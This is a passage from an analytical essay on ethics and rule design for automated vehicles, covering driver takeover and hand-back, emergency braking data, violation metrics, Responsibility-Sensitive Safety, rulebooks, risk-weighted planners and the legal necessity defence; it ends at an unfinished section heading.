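In the hay bale case, the device might do the opposite of what the ethicist wanted. The American definition of emergency braking includes objects in the car's path, although the required tests use only vehicles and pedestrians. A system that recognised the bale could brake harder and make the collision from behind worse. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, describes a similar problem with a deer, which may move off while the lorry driver behind fails to notice the sudden braking. Handling either case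 well would require a sensor that detects traffic behind the car and a rule for comparing a collision ahead with one from behind.

For the weaving driver, a correction that lasts a second or two may be better than the ethicist's answer, because it takes away far less of the driver's autonomy than taking over the steering. GenEth allows only two actions, and the ethicist might well have preferred the brief correction if it had been one of them.

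### Handing control back

A car that has taken control also needs a rule for returning it to the driver. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control* (Narayanan, 2019) is an early attempt to cover both decisions with one program. The program converts three readings (distance to the vehicle ahead, position in the lane, and speed) each into degrees of low and high risk. A speed of 40 mph or less is entirely low-risk, 80 mph or more is entirely high-risk, and 60 mph is half low-risk and half high-risk.

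The program then judges whether taking control would be right, as a matter of duty, and whether it would be good, given the effect on the driver's autonomy. The principles for both judgements have the same form: taking control is right (or good) if all three risks are high, and wrong (or bad) if all three are low. A final step combines the two judgements into one score.

Narayanan ran the program on simulated readings and used a learning algorithm to extract rules from the results. Under these rules, the car should take over when the distance risk is at least 5 out of 10, the lane risk is at least 8 and the speed is above 66 mph. Of 308 samples, 61 came out in favour of taking over, 227 did not, and 20 were borderline. The simulation took more samples when the readings were changing quickly, so these counts do not represent shares of driving time.

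Narayanan wanted principles that nobody would dispute, and got them by covering only extreme cases. Suppose a driver at 30 mph, in the middle of the lane, is about to run into a stopped car. The distance risk is high but the other two are low, so neither principle applies and both judgements stay at 5.5, the midpoint of their scale. The program puts this case in the grey area, although it is the standard case for emergency braking. It also puts the Andersons' weaving driver there, along with a speeding driver who is centred in the lane on an empty road.

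Narayanan uses the same rule for handing control back as for leaving the driver alone. The car may give up control once the readings return to the safe range. But all three readings describe the car and its surroundings, not the driver. If the driver falls asleep and the car takes over, slows down and returns to the middle of the lane, the rule allows it to hand control back while the driver is still asleep.

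Drivers who are awake may not be ready to take over either. Goodall cites a simulator experiment in which people riding in an automated car had seven seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle. They swerved and braked excessively and failed to check their blind spots. In other studies he mentions, drivers who had been blindfolded in automated vehicles needed five or six seconds to assess the situation after removing the blindfold, and up to a minute to drive like people who had not worn one. Since no program can predict with certainty what other road users will do six seconds ahead, Goodall concludes that the car must often act without waiting for its driver.

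Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, the driver remains legally responsible throughout and can intervene at any moment with the steering, brakes, accelerator or gears. The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver stops paying attention, it must give warnings and, if the driver doesn't respond, stop the car. UNECE, which hosts the UN vehicle forum behind the regulation, acknowledges that such monitoring detects only physical signs, so it can miss a driver who is looking straight ahead but thinking about something else.

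The requirement to stop improves on Narayanan's rule because it specifies what the car should do when nobody is fit to drive. Under a fuller hand-back rule, the car would keep control until conditions were calm and the driver had given some sign, such as a firm steering movement in response to a prompt. It would then return control gradually. The EU lane-keeping rules already require a gradual return on a small scale, since steering support may not drop suddenly when a driver overrides a correction.

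### What happens on the road

Emergency braking prevents many crashes between cars but is less effective at protecting pedestrians. In January 2025, PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US government, published a study that matched the equipment of tens of millions of vehicles to police crash reports. Emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%, even though this is the case where the law and the ethicist agree most clearly that the car should step in.

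On 24 November, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet FMVSS 127, its standard for automatic emergency braking. Recent track tests may help explain the proposal. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that, in preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, the braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

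Almost all new light vehicles in the United States already have some form of automatic emergency braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. That estimate is a forecast for cars that pass the tests, so it is not evidence about the cars now on the road. The carmakers' association has challenged the standard in court, and its president predicted that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

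False braking is the main way these systems could frustrate a careful driver. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, from a magazine for truck drivers, describes reports of trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails on a bend. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road, and it remains open. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Eighteen complaints do not show how often false braking happens, and trucks differ from cars in weight and handling. But drivers pass shadows far more often than they face real emergencies, so even a tiny error rate per shadow could make false alarms more common than rescues.

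FMVSS 127 includes a test for unnecessary automatic braking. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and the system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. That limit is about half the deceleration that European rules require for emergency braking. A car can pass and still brake unnecessarily for something the test doesn't include.

Switching off matters most for speed assistance, because drivers can do it on every trip. The EU regulation requires carmakers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system on, with it off, and with the driver overriding the limit. National authorities had to pass on combined figures at least every six months for two years from July 2024. The on and off figures are separate for sounds, vibrating pedals, stiffer pedals and speed control, so the Commission can compare how well drivers tolerate each.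 The figures don't record why drivers switch the system off, so they combine drivers who are tired of false readings with drivers who want to speed. Only the first group would leave a more accurate system on.

### Autonomy and risk to others

The usual legal argument for letting the driver override the car is that the driver is responsible. It would be unfair to punish someone for a collision that the car caused and would not let them prevent. This is a good argument against taking control from the driver while leaving them with the blame. It is a weaker argument against taking both from the driver, which is roughly what happens from Level 3 upwards. It also does little for pedestrians, who care more about not being hit than about who is liable.

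A better argument for deferring to the driver is that the driver may have noticed something the car hasn't, such as a wobbling cyclist or a passenger having trouble breathing. But the car may also have detected a child whom the driver missed. One way to decide which to trust is to ask whether the driver is paying attention, and a deliberate override is fairly good evidence of that, since a sleeping driver is unlikely to steer firmly against a correction. This makes the 50-newton limit on lane keeping more sensible than it looks, because it leaves alert drivers in charge and lets the car help the others.

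That reasoning does not apply to the driver at 180 km/h, who is alert and knows how fast the car is going. The only good reason to overrule this driver is the danger to other people. The German commission's defence of unreasonable choices is weakest here, because a person's freedom to take risks does not normally include risking strangers' lives.

But the danger to others does not justify every intervention. Goodall imagines an automated car waiting at a pedestrian crossing when a distracted driver approaches from behind. The automated car could move into the next lane to protect its passengers, but the other car might then hit someone on the crossing. If it stayed, it would shield anyone crossing. American common law imposes no general duty to rescue, and Goodall thinks most people would reject a car that let its passenger suffer a crippling injury to save a stranger. Braking for a pedestrian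 or limiting a speeding driver requires only that a car be kept from harming people, which is a much more modest aim than using it to protect them from somebody else's car.

So the ethicist has the stronger argument about extreme speeding, and the law could partly adopt that view even if cars sometimes misread signs. A car could refuse to go more than 50 km/h above the highest limit in the country, which would still let someone reach a hospital very quickly. That cap wouldn't stop someone driving at 110 km/h in a town, where the car has to know the local limit. There the driver's override could lapse every half minute, so that the driver had to press through again. A parent with a sick child would hardly notice, and a misread sign would be a nuisance instead of a hazard.

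## Measuring violations and ranking rules that conflict

An inspector can pass or fail a car against a fixed limit, such as the 30 centimetres in the EU's lane-keeping rules. But when every available path breaks some rule, a planner has to compare how badly each path breaks each rule, and it needs a ranking of the rules.

### Turning a rule into a number

A violation metric measures how badly a course of events breaks a rule, with zero meaning full compliance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how they used such metrics in self-driving cars at their company, nuTonomy. They treat no outcome as impossible. Even if every path ends badly, the car has to take the least bad one, so a metric has to distinguish minor violations from serious ones.

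Their example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. The crudest metric is 0 if the car stays below the limit and 1 if it doesn't, so a car already slightly over the limit scores no worse for going much faster. They suggest counting the seconds spent over the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the highest excess. If one car drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds and another at 70 km/h for four, the slower car scores worse when only seconds are counted (10 against 4) but better when they are multiplied by the excess (50 against 100).

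The multiplied version applies the highest excess to the whole period, so a car that does 46 km/h for 59 seconds and 75 km/h for one second scores 60 × 30 = 1,800, the same as a car that does 75 km/h for the full minute. Adding up the excess second by second would give 89 for the first car and 1,800 for the second.

Censi and colleagues propose measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Under this metric, a car that can't avoid hitting someone will slow down as much as possible. Energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts the score to about a quarter. But the metric adds up energy across people, so hitting one pedestrian at 40 km/h counts about the same as hitting four at 20 km/h. An engineer who chose this metric would therefore be deciding how to offset victims against one another, an issue on which the German commission could not agree.

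A worse problem arises if the software estimates body mass. A pedestrian struck by a much heavier car absorbs energy roughly in proportion to the pedestrian's mass, so a child of 30 kg would count for less than half as much as an adult of 75 kg. If the car had to hit one of them, it would hit the child. Designers can remove this fault by giving every pedestrian the same standard mass, but only if they notice it.

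Lane keeping is easier to measure. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that reaches one metre into the next lane and scores 1 metre. The paper then scales scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, first over time and then over all the people or objects involved, by taking either the sum or the maximum. If a car passes five cyclists, each 10 cm too close, the sum is 50 cm and the maximum is 10 cm. If it passes only one of them too close, but by 40 cm, the sum and the maximum are both 40 cm. The second case is therefore the smaller violation by the sum but the larger by the maximum.

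### A safe following distance

Traffic law requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance without giving a number. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, provides a formula for one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present the model as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. They build it from five common-sense rules:

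1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

They wanted a mathematical proof of safety because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They estimated that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of test driving, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning code.

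The following distance comes from the first rule and a worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and after that brakes only as hard as the model requires. The safe distance is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the acceleration during that time, b the braking of the car behind and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.) The first two terms are the distance covered before the car behind starts to brake, the next is its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the car ahead stops.

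Take two cars at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 5 m/s² and braking by the lead car of 8 m/s²:

12.5 + 0.4 + 70.2 − 39.1 = 44 metres

If we assume that the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it needs 52.1 metres to stop instead of 39.1, and the safe distance shrinks to 31 metres.

| Hardest braking assumed for the lead car | Safe distance at 90 km/h |
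|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 31 m |
| 7 m/s² | 38 m |
| 8 m/s² | 44 m |
| 10 m/s² | 52 m |
| No limit (it stops dead) | 83 m |

A following driver, human or automated, cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, so the assumption is a choice about risk. In the model's worst case, a car that keeps a 31-metre gap hits the lead car at about 41 km/h if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² after all. Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At this speed, with cars 4.5 metres long, a lane carries about 2,500 cars an hour with 31-metre gaps and about 1,900 with 44-metre gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, because they determine what any driver may assume about others.

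Regulators have begun to do so. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes a response time of 0.75 s and an assumed braking of 7 m/s² for the other car from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The regulation uses a different model, but the assumption has the same role. Engineers don't agree on the other values either. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes a set of values with a shorter response time (0.3 s) but gentler braking (4 m/s²), which gives 50 metres in the example above.

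Fixed values also become either unsafe or too cautious when the road surface changes, as work cited in *VLM-CASE* (2026) shows. If rain cuts the car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s² and the lead car's from 8 to 6 m/s², the safe distance rises from 44 to 78 metres.

After the response time, the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so the proof only needs to cover those two moments. A car that starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the distance stops being safe, therefore never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B. The model handles each pair of cars separately, and the car obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. This works only because the duty to keep a safe distance falls on the car behind. If a car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, it might have to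 accelerate and brake at the same time.

The proof guarantees that the car will not cause such a crash. This is a weaker guarantee than safety, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. Hasuo concludes that a vehicle is not legally responsible for a crash as long as it respects the five rules, which appeals to manufacturers worried about open-ended liability. Passengers may find the guarantee less reassuring than manufacturers do.

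### Rulebooks

RSS quantifies one rule, while a rulebook, invented by Censi and colleagues, is a set of rules with violation metrics and a priority order. One rule can rank above another, two rules can share a rank, or two rules can have no ranking between them. In an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions ranks above using the indicators correctly.

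The ranking of rules produces a ranking of paths. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths. For simplicity, they score three of the rules as 0 or 1.

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance from obstacle | Path length |
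|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: straight on | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: cross the line and pass wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d*: cross the line, longer way round | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rulebook puts blockage at the top and path length at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance come between them and aren't ranked against each other. Every other path beats *a*, which is blocked, and *c* beats *d* because it is shorter. But *b* does better on lane keeping and *c* on clearance, so the rulebook leaves the choice between them open.

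The ranking of the two middle rules determines the choice. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past in its lane. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line to leave more room. Censi and colleagues got these two behaviours when they tried both rankings in the planner of their research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle.

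The order of paths is always transitive, so no rulebook can produce a cycle like the one in GenEth's driving principle. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, and take any rule on which x does worse than z. On that rule, either x does worse than y or y does worse than z. By the definition, there must then be a higher rule on which x beats y or y beats z. If x also beats z on that higher rule, the definition is satisfied for the original rule. If not, x must do worse than y or y worse than z on the higher rule too, so the definition requires a still higher rule. Because a rulebook has a finite number of rules, repeating this step must eventually lead to a rule on which x beats z.

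The ranking can also encode a preference that is harder to defend. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false detections of two vehicles that had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 m/s, and with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the oncoming vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

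Censi and colleagues say that this ranking fully captures the idea of RSS. It also puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing impact speed. One argument for this is that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, and the German commission's Rule 9 protects people who did not create the risk. But the rule as written protects the car's owner from liability just as much. Few people would think the ranking right if the faster impact killed someone and the slower one would only have bruised an innocent driver.

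### Adding rules without undoing the old ones

In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. With that many rules, an engineer who adds one cannot easily foresee which earlier decisions it will overturn.

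Their theorem identifies three changes that keep every strict preference between paths that the old rulebook contained:

- ranking two rules that had no ranking between them
- merging rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum with positive weights
- adding a new rule below all the others.

A new rule is sure to preserve earlier rankings only if it goes at the bottom, where it can only separate paths that used to tie. Suppose lane keeping ranks above clearance, so that *b* is the best path, and an engineer adds a top-ranked rule against startling a horse on the verge beside *b*. Path *b* now comes last. Adding the horse rule without ranking it against any other rule also changes the earlier ranking. Path *b* used to beat *a*, but it does worse than *a* on the horse rule, and there is no higher rule to outweigh that, so the rulebook no longer prefers either path to the other.

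This is awkward because the rules people discover late, for instance after a crash, often belong near the top. Engineers can still add them there, but the theorem implies that they then have to recheck the old cases, while a region can add its own minor customs at the bottom without rechecking anything. Censi and colleagues conclude that public authorities should fix the high-level rules on safety and liability after an informed public debate, and leave the rest to manufacturers. They think only human safety has an undisputed place, which is at the top.

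Recent rulebooks are larger and more exact. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with numerical thresholds. A car passing a cyclist must leave 2.5 metres at 10 m/s and about 3.1 metres at 20 m/s, and this rule has the same priority level as the rule against hitting the cyclist. On a narrow road a car can hardly leave 2.5 metres without crossing the centre line, so a large threshold creates conflicts that a smaller one would avoid. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark, sorts its rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. Engineers can reorder whole groups for a special situation, such as an ambulance on duty, instead of revisiting every pair of rules.

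A planner can use such a ranking directly. Xiao and colleagues assign every rule to a class and rank the classes in a single order of importance. Their planner first looks for a path that keeps every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class alone, then the second-lowest alone, then both together, and so on upwards until it finds a path the car can physically drive. The maximum number of combinations doubles with each added class, from eight with three classes to 4,096 with twelve. Trying that many could take too long on a moving car, although most situations should need only the first few.

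### How a tiny gain can outweigh a large loss

A complete ranking of rules gives lexical priority, in which lower rules only break ties. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes comparing two paths on the most important rules that they break, and moving to less important rules only if the scores are the same. Exact ties are rare with continuous metrics, so the lower rules may seldom have any effect.

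Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a country road, with 20 other cars following. If it overtakes, the chance of seriously injuring someone is 2.1 in a million. If it stays behind, the chance is 2.0 in a million, and the 20 drivers lose three minutes each, an hour in total. If injury risk ranks above delay, the car stays behind. That may well be the right choice, but accepting an hour of delay to reduce the risk by one in ten million implies that a serious injury is at least as bad as 1,100 years of waiting. If the difference in risk were a thousand times smaller, the car would still stay behind, and the implied figure would be over a million years. Taken literally, the ranking would rule out driving at all, because any trip adds some risk of injury.

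Lexical priority is attractive because no number of minor conveniences can justify running someone over, and nobody has to put a price on an injury. The German commission's Rule 7, which puts human life above property, is an example of lexical priority.

Metrics with a threshold reduce the problem. If a clearance rule scores zero for any gap above 1.5 metres, the car won't cross the road just to widen a gap from 1.6 metres to 1.7. Rounding also helps. If the software rounds every risk to the nearest one in a million, both options above score 2 and the choice depends on the delay. The order stays transitive, though a tiny difference still matters at the boundary, where 2.49 rounds to 2 and 2.51 to 3. Ignoring any difference smaller than one in a million, instead of rounding, can bring cycles back because small losses add up over a series of comparisons.

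Lexical comparison also makes testing strict. Xiao and colleagues propose failing a path whenever their method finds a better one, but they point out that a path could then fail because the alternative's violation is very slightly smaller. They suggest giving such paths a "provisional pass" and investigating them further.

Weighted sums are the main alternative to lexical priority. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats both as special cases of a rulebook. A weighted sum gives all the rules equal rank, while lexical priority ranks every rule above or below every other. Many practical systems will combine the two, with strict priority between groups of rules and weights within each group. Rules within a group still need a common scale. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, speed and lane keeping have equal rank, and a path whose worst score on the two rules is 0.35 beats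 one whose worst score is 0.40. This comparison makes sense only if someone has decided how many kilometres per hour are as bad as a metre over the line.

### Weighing risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the best-known weighted system for this purpose, a planner meant to follow the European experts' advice on distributing risk fairly. The paper defines the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, but not on age or sex. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the combined change in speed.

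The planner follows five principles:

- **Overall risk:** keep the average risk to all road users low.
- **Equality:** keep the differences between their risks small.
- **Worst-off:** keep the greatest possible harm to anyone low, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of people who create the danger, though never no weight.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** reject any path above a set level of risk if there is an acceptable alternative.

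The last of these is a filter applied before the others, so it has lexical priority over them. The planner combines the other four in a weighted sum and adds terms for comfort and progress. If no acceptable path exists, it drops those two terms and considers only risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own passengers to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Harm in the simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, but total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to an imprecise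 risk model and the small number of crashes. They also had to leave out responsibility, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. The simulation is therefore evidence that the planner shifts estimated risk, but much weaker evidence that it prevents injuries.

The simulation gave all the principles equal weight, which is a poor default. Suppose two road users face risks of 0 and 0.03 on one path and 0.03 each on another, and the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths. On the first path, the average risk is 0.015 and the difference is 0.03, for a total of 0.045. On the second, the average is 0.03 and the difference is zero, for a total of 0.03. The planner chooses the second path because its total is lower, even though that path endangers one person more and helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this example, the planner would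 choose the first path if equality had less than half the weight of overall risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to a social consensus. This is reasonable, but the public would need to see examples like this one before choosing, because a weight can seem harmless to people who haven't seen a case where it determines the outcome.

### Learning a ranking from people's preferences

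Engineers can also try to learn the trade-offs from people's choices. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Ethical Decision Head* for crashes that braking cannot prevent. In each of 200 scenarios, the program chooses to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. People compared pairs of outcomes and picked the one they considered more ethical. A reward model then learned from these choices to give each action a single score. The larger the difference between two actions' scores, the higher the predicted chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring action. A difference of 1, for example, corresponds to a 73% chance.

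Mbrice and colleagues tested the program against a utilitarian rule that always minimises casualties. The program followed the rule in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%) when human preferences shaped its training. Without them, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that people rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the program learned ethics as people practise it.

That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. Only two people, both from a college population, provided the preferences, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that the finding may reflect just that pair. The program also never swerved left, although that was correct under the rule in half of all the scenarios and always doing so would have scored about 50%. It continued to swerve right, and a preference for self-sacrifice would hardly explain the difference. A fault in training seems at least as likely, especially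 as the paper's own analysis shows the reward model overfitting to noise in the preferences.

Another weakness of the test is that, if people don't want cars simply to minimise casualties, a program that has learned their preferences perfectly should disagree with a casualty-minimising rule. To find out whether the program learned those preferences, Mbrice and colleagues would need to compare its choices with new choices by the same people.

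Trade-offs are also harder to see in learned scores. In the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, an engineer can read the weight on equality and find the levelling-down case by hand. In the learned system, the same trade-off would be spread over thousands of neural network parameters. Censi and colleagues offer a sensible compromise in which the car can learn details such as the usual clearance from parked cars, while engineers write the safety rules by hand and rank them highest. Bad data can then make the car drive rudely or timidly, but not dangerously, as long as the hand-written rules are adequate.

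### Translating traffic law by machine

All these systems need rules in a form that software can check. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys more than a decade of work on writing such rules. Much of it uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a certain time. Some versions also give a number for how far a car is from breaking a rule, which can serve as a violation metric. Encoding an entire traffic code by hand is so slow that researchers usually begin with a small part, such as the rules for motorways.

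Language models could speed up the translation of traffic rules into formal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that an early system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn German and international traffic rules into temporal logic. People still checked its output, a step that more recent projects try to remove.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model had to translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language made of logical statements. Their method has the model first identify who may or must do what, and under which conditions. The model then describes the traffic scene, including facts the rule leaves unstated, such as that the line separates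 two directions of traffic. Finally, it writes the code and explains it.

The staged method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly (75%). Giving the model 19 worked examples and the plain rule produced 12 correct translations (60%), and replacing the plain rule with a simplified legal English version produced 11 (55%). Compared with the plain-language version, the staged method corrected four translations and introduced one error, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

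Two of the gaps that Zin and colleagues found have little to do with the model's ability. Where a rule requires a sufficient distance, the model writes a condition called "safe distance" but gives no value, because the law contains none. Courts sometimes provide one, as in a rule from the same set that forbids stopping less than three metres from the line. Otherwise someone has to choose a number, using RSS or another method. The translations also did not consistently establish which rule takes priority when two conflict. A better model might recover more of the priorities in the law, but a rulebook also needs some that legislators never decided.

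Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked on a larger scale, with 310 provisions from Chinese traffic law. Their main difficulty was finding the provisions that apply to a given situation. A language model asked about traffic lights, for example, tends to bring in rules about junctions even where the text doesn't mention them. So they sorted road situations into a tree of 227 categories and trained a small model to match each provision to its categories. The software retrieves a provision only if the situation meets all its conditions, and the model then lists what the car must and must not do.

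The test used 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios, which reduced to 896 different combinations of road features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the derived requirements scored 0.733 for things the car must do and 0.772 for things it must not do, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best competing methods. These are large improvements, but the scores measure how many words the output shares with a human-written answer, so a requirement with one wrong word, such as "left" instead of "right", would lose very little.

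Jian and colleagues also turned the system into a monitor that checks a moving car against the law. They used it on 20 automated driving systems in a national competition in China, on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to road users such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported. The organisers had chosen situations likely to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The 85% also includes both cars that straddled a dashed line and cars that crossed a double solid one, so it doesn't show how serious the violations were.

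## When a driving rule may be broken

An automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line prohibits crossing into it. Whether the car may cross anyway depends largely on the reason for crossing.

Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h and the cyclist falls 35 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 42 metres to stop, so if it only brakes, it will hit her at about 38 km/h. It would miss her if it steered across the line. If the cyclist is just riding slowly, crossing the line mainly saves time. A car that follows her at 25 km/h instead of driving at 50 km/h loses 72 seconds per kilometre.

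### Care, harm and the traffic code

D'Amato and colleagues, a team from Ford and Stanford University, rank three duties for such cases:

1. Keep the duty of care to every road user. The car may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. Actively avoid harm. The car sets aside a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, keeping the rule would do more harm, and breaking it would not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
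3. Follow the traffic code. Where the code is explicit, the car obeys it. Where the code calls for judgement, the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, if the risk is reasonable.

In the software, the duty of care becomes a minimum distance from each road user, which can vary with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. It is shorter than the RSS following distance, because a car that has to keep very far from everybody runs out of ways to escape. When the planner predicts a collision, it works through four options and takes the first that is physically possible:

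1. Avoid the collision, keep the minimum distance from everyone and obey the code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but come closer than the minimum distance to the person or object in the way.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, provided that the manoeuvre ends with the car back within the code or in a safe state.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to make the collision less severe.

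Under every option, the car must keep its minimum distance from everyone else. If the cyclist falls, the planner reaches the third option and the car crosses the empty lane. If she is only riding slowly, no collision is imminent, so the car stays behind her.

Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer on the team, defends the strict part of this scheme in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Some developers favour "naturalistic" driving, in which the car speeds if the people around it do. Gerdes replies that this has no legal basis, and that traffic law is how people hold automated cars to account. If developers think a rule slows traffic without making anyone safer, D'Amato and colleagues want them to raise it with the regulator.

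### The necessity defence

The legal support for crossing the line is the defence of necessity. A defendant who pleads it admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. The details differ between American states. Florida's standard jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues quote, set six conditions:

- The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger, and had not caused it intentionally.
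- The danger threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
- The harm was real and imminent.
- The defendant had no other reasonable way to avoid the danger.
- The defendant broke the law in order to avoid it.
- The harm avoided outweighed the harm done.

The case of the fallen cyclist meets all six conditions. The case of the slow cyclist fails the second, since being late for work is not significant harm in this sense. Swerving into a lane that isn't clearly visible may fail the last, because the harm it might do is unknown, and a court could find the swerve negligent.

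In *People v. Morris*, a 1987 California appeal about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can reasonably be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". D'Amato and colleagues cite the case to show that the law is more flexible than the traffic code. But their own second duty lets a car break a rule only to avoid an imminent collision, so a robotaxi with a bleeding passenger would apparently have to keep to the speed limit. The judge and the Andersons' ethicist would both have been more lenient.

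The necessity defence is also harder to apply to a car's software than to a driver. A defendant who created the emergency may lose the defence, yet D'Amato and colleagues sensibly want the car to avoid the collision even if its own mistake led to it. Someone may then be held liable for breaking the rule, but that is better than hitting a cyclist to obey it. All the court decisions they discuss concern human drivers, whereas a company that programs a car to cross a lane line makes that choice months before any emergency. A court might consider such planning prudent, but none of these cases settles the question.

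### When another car is coming

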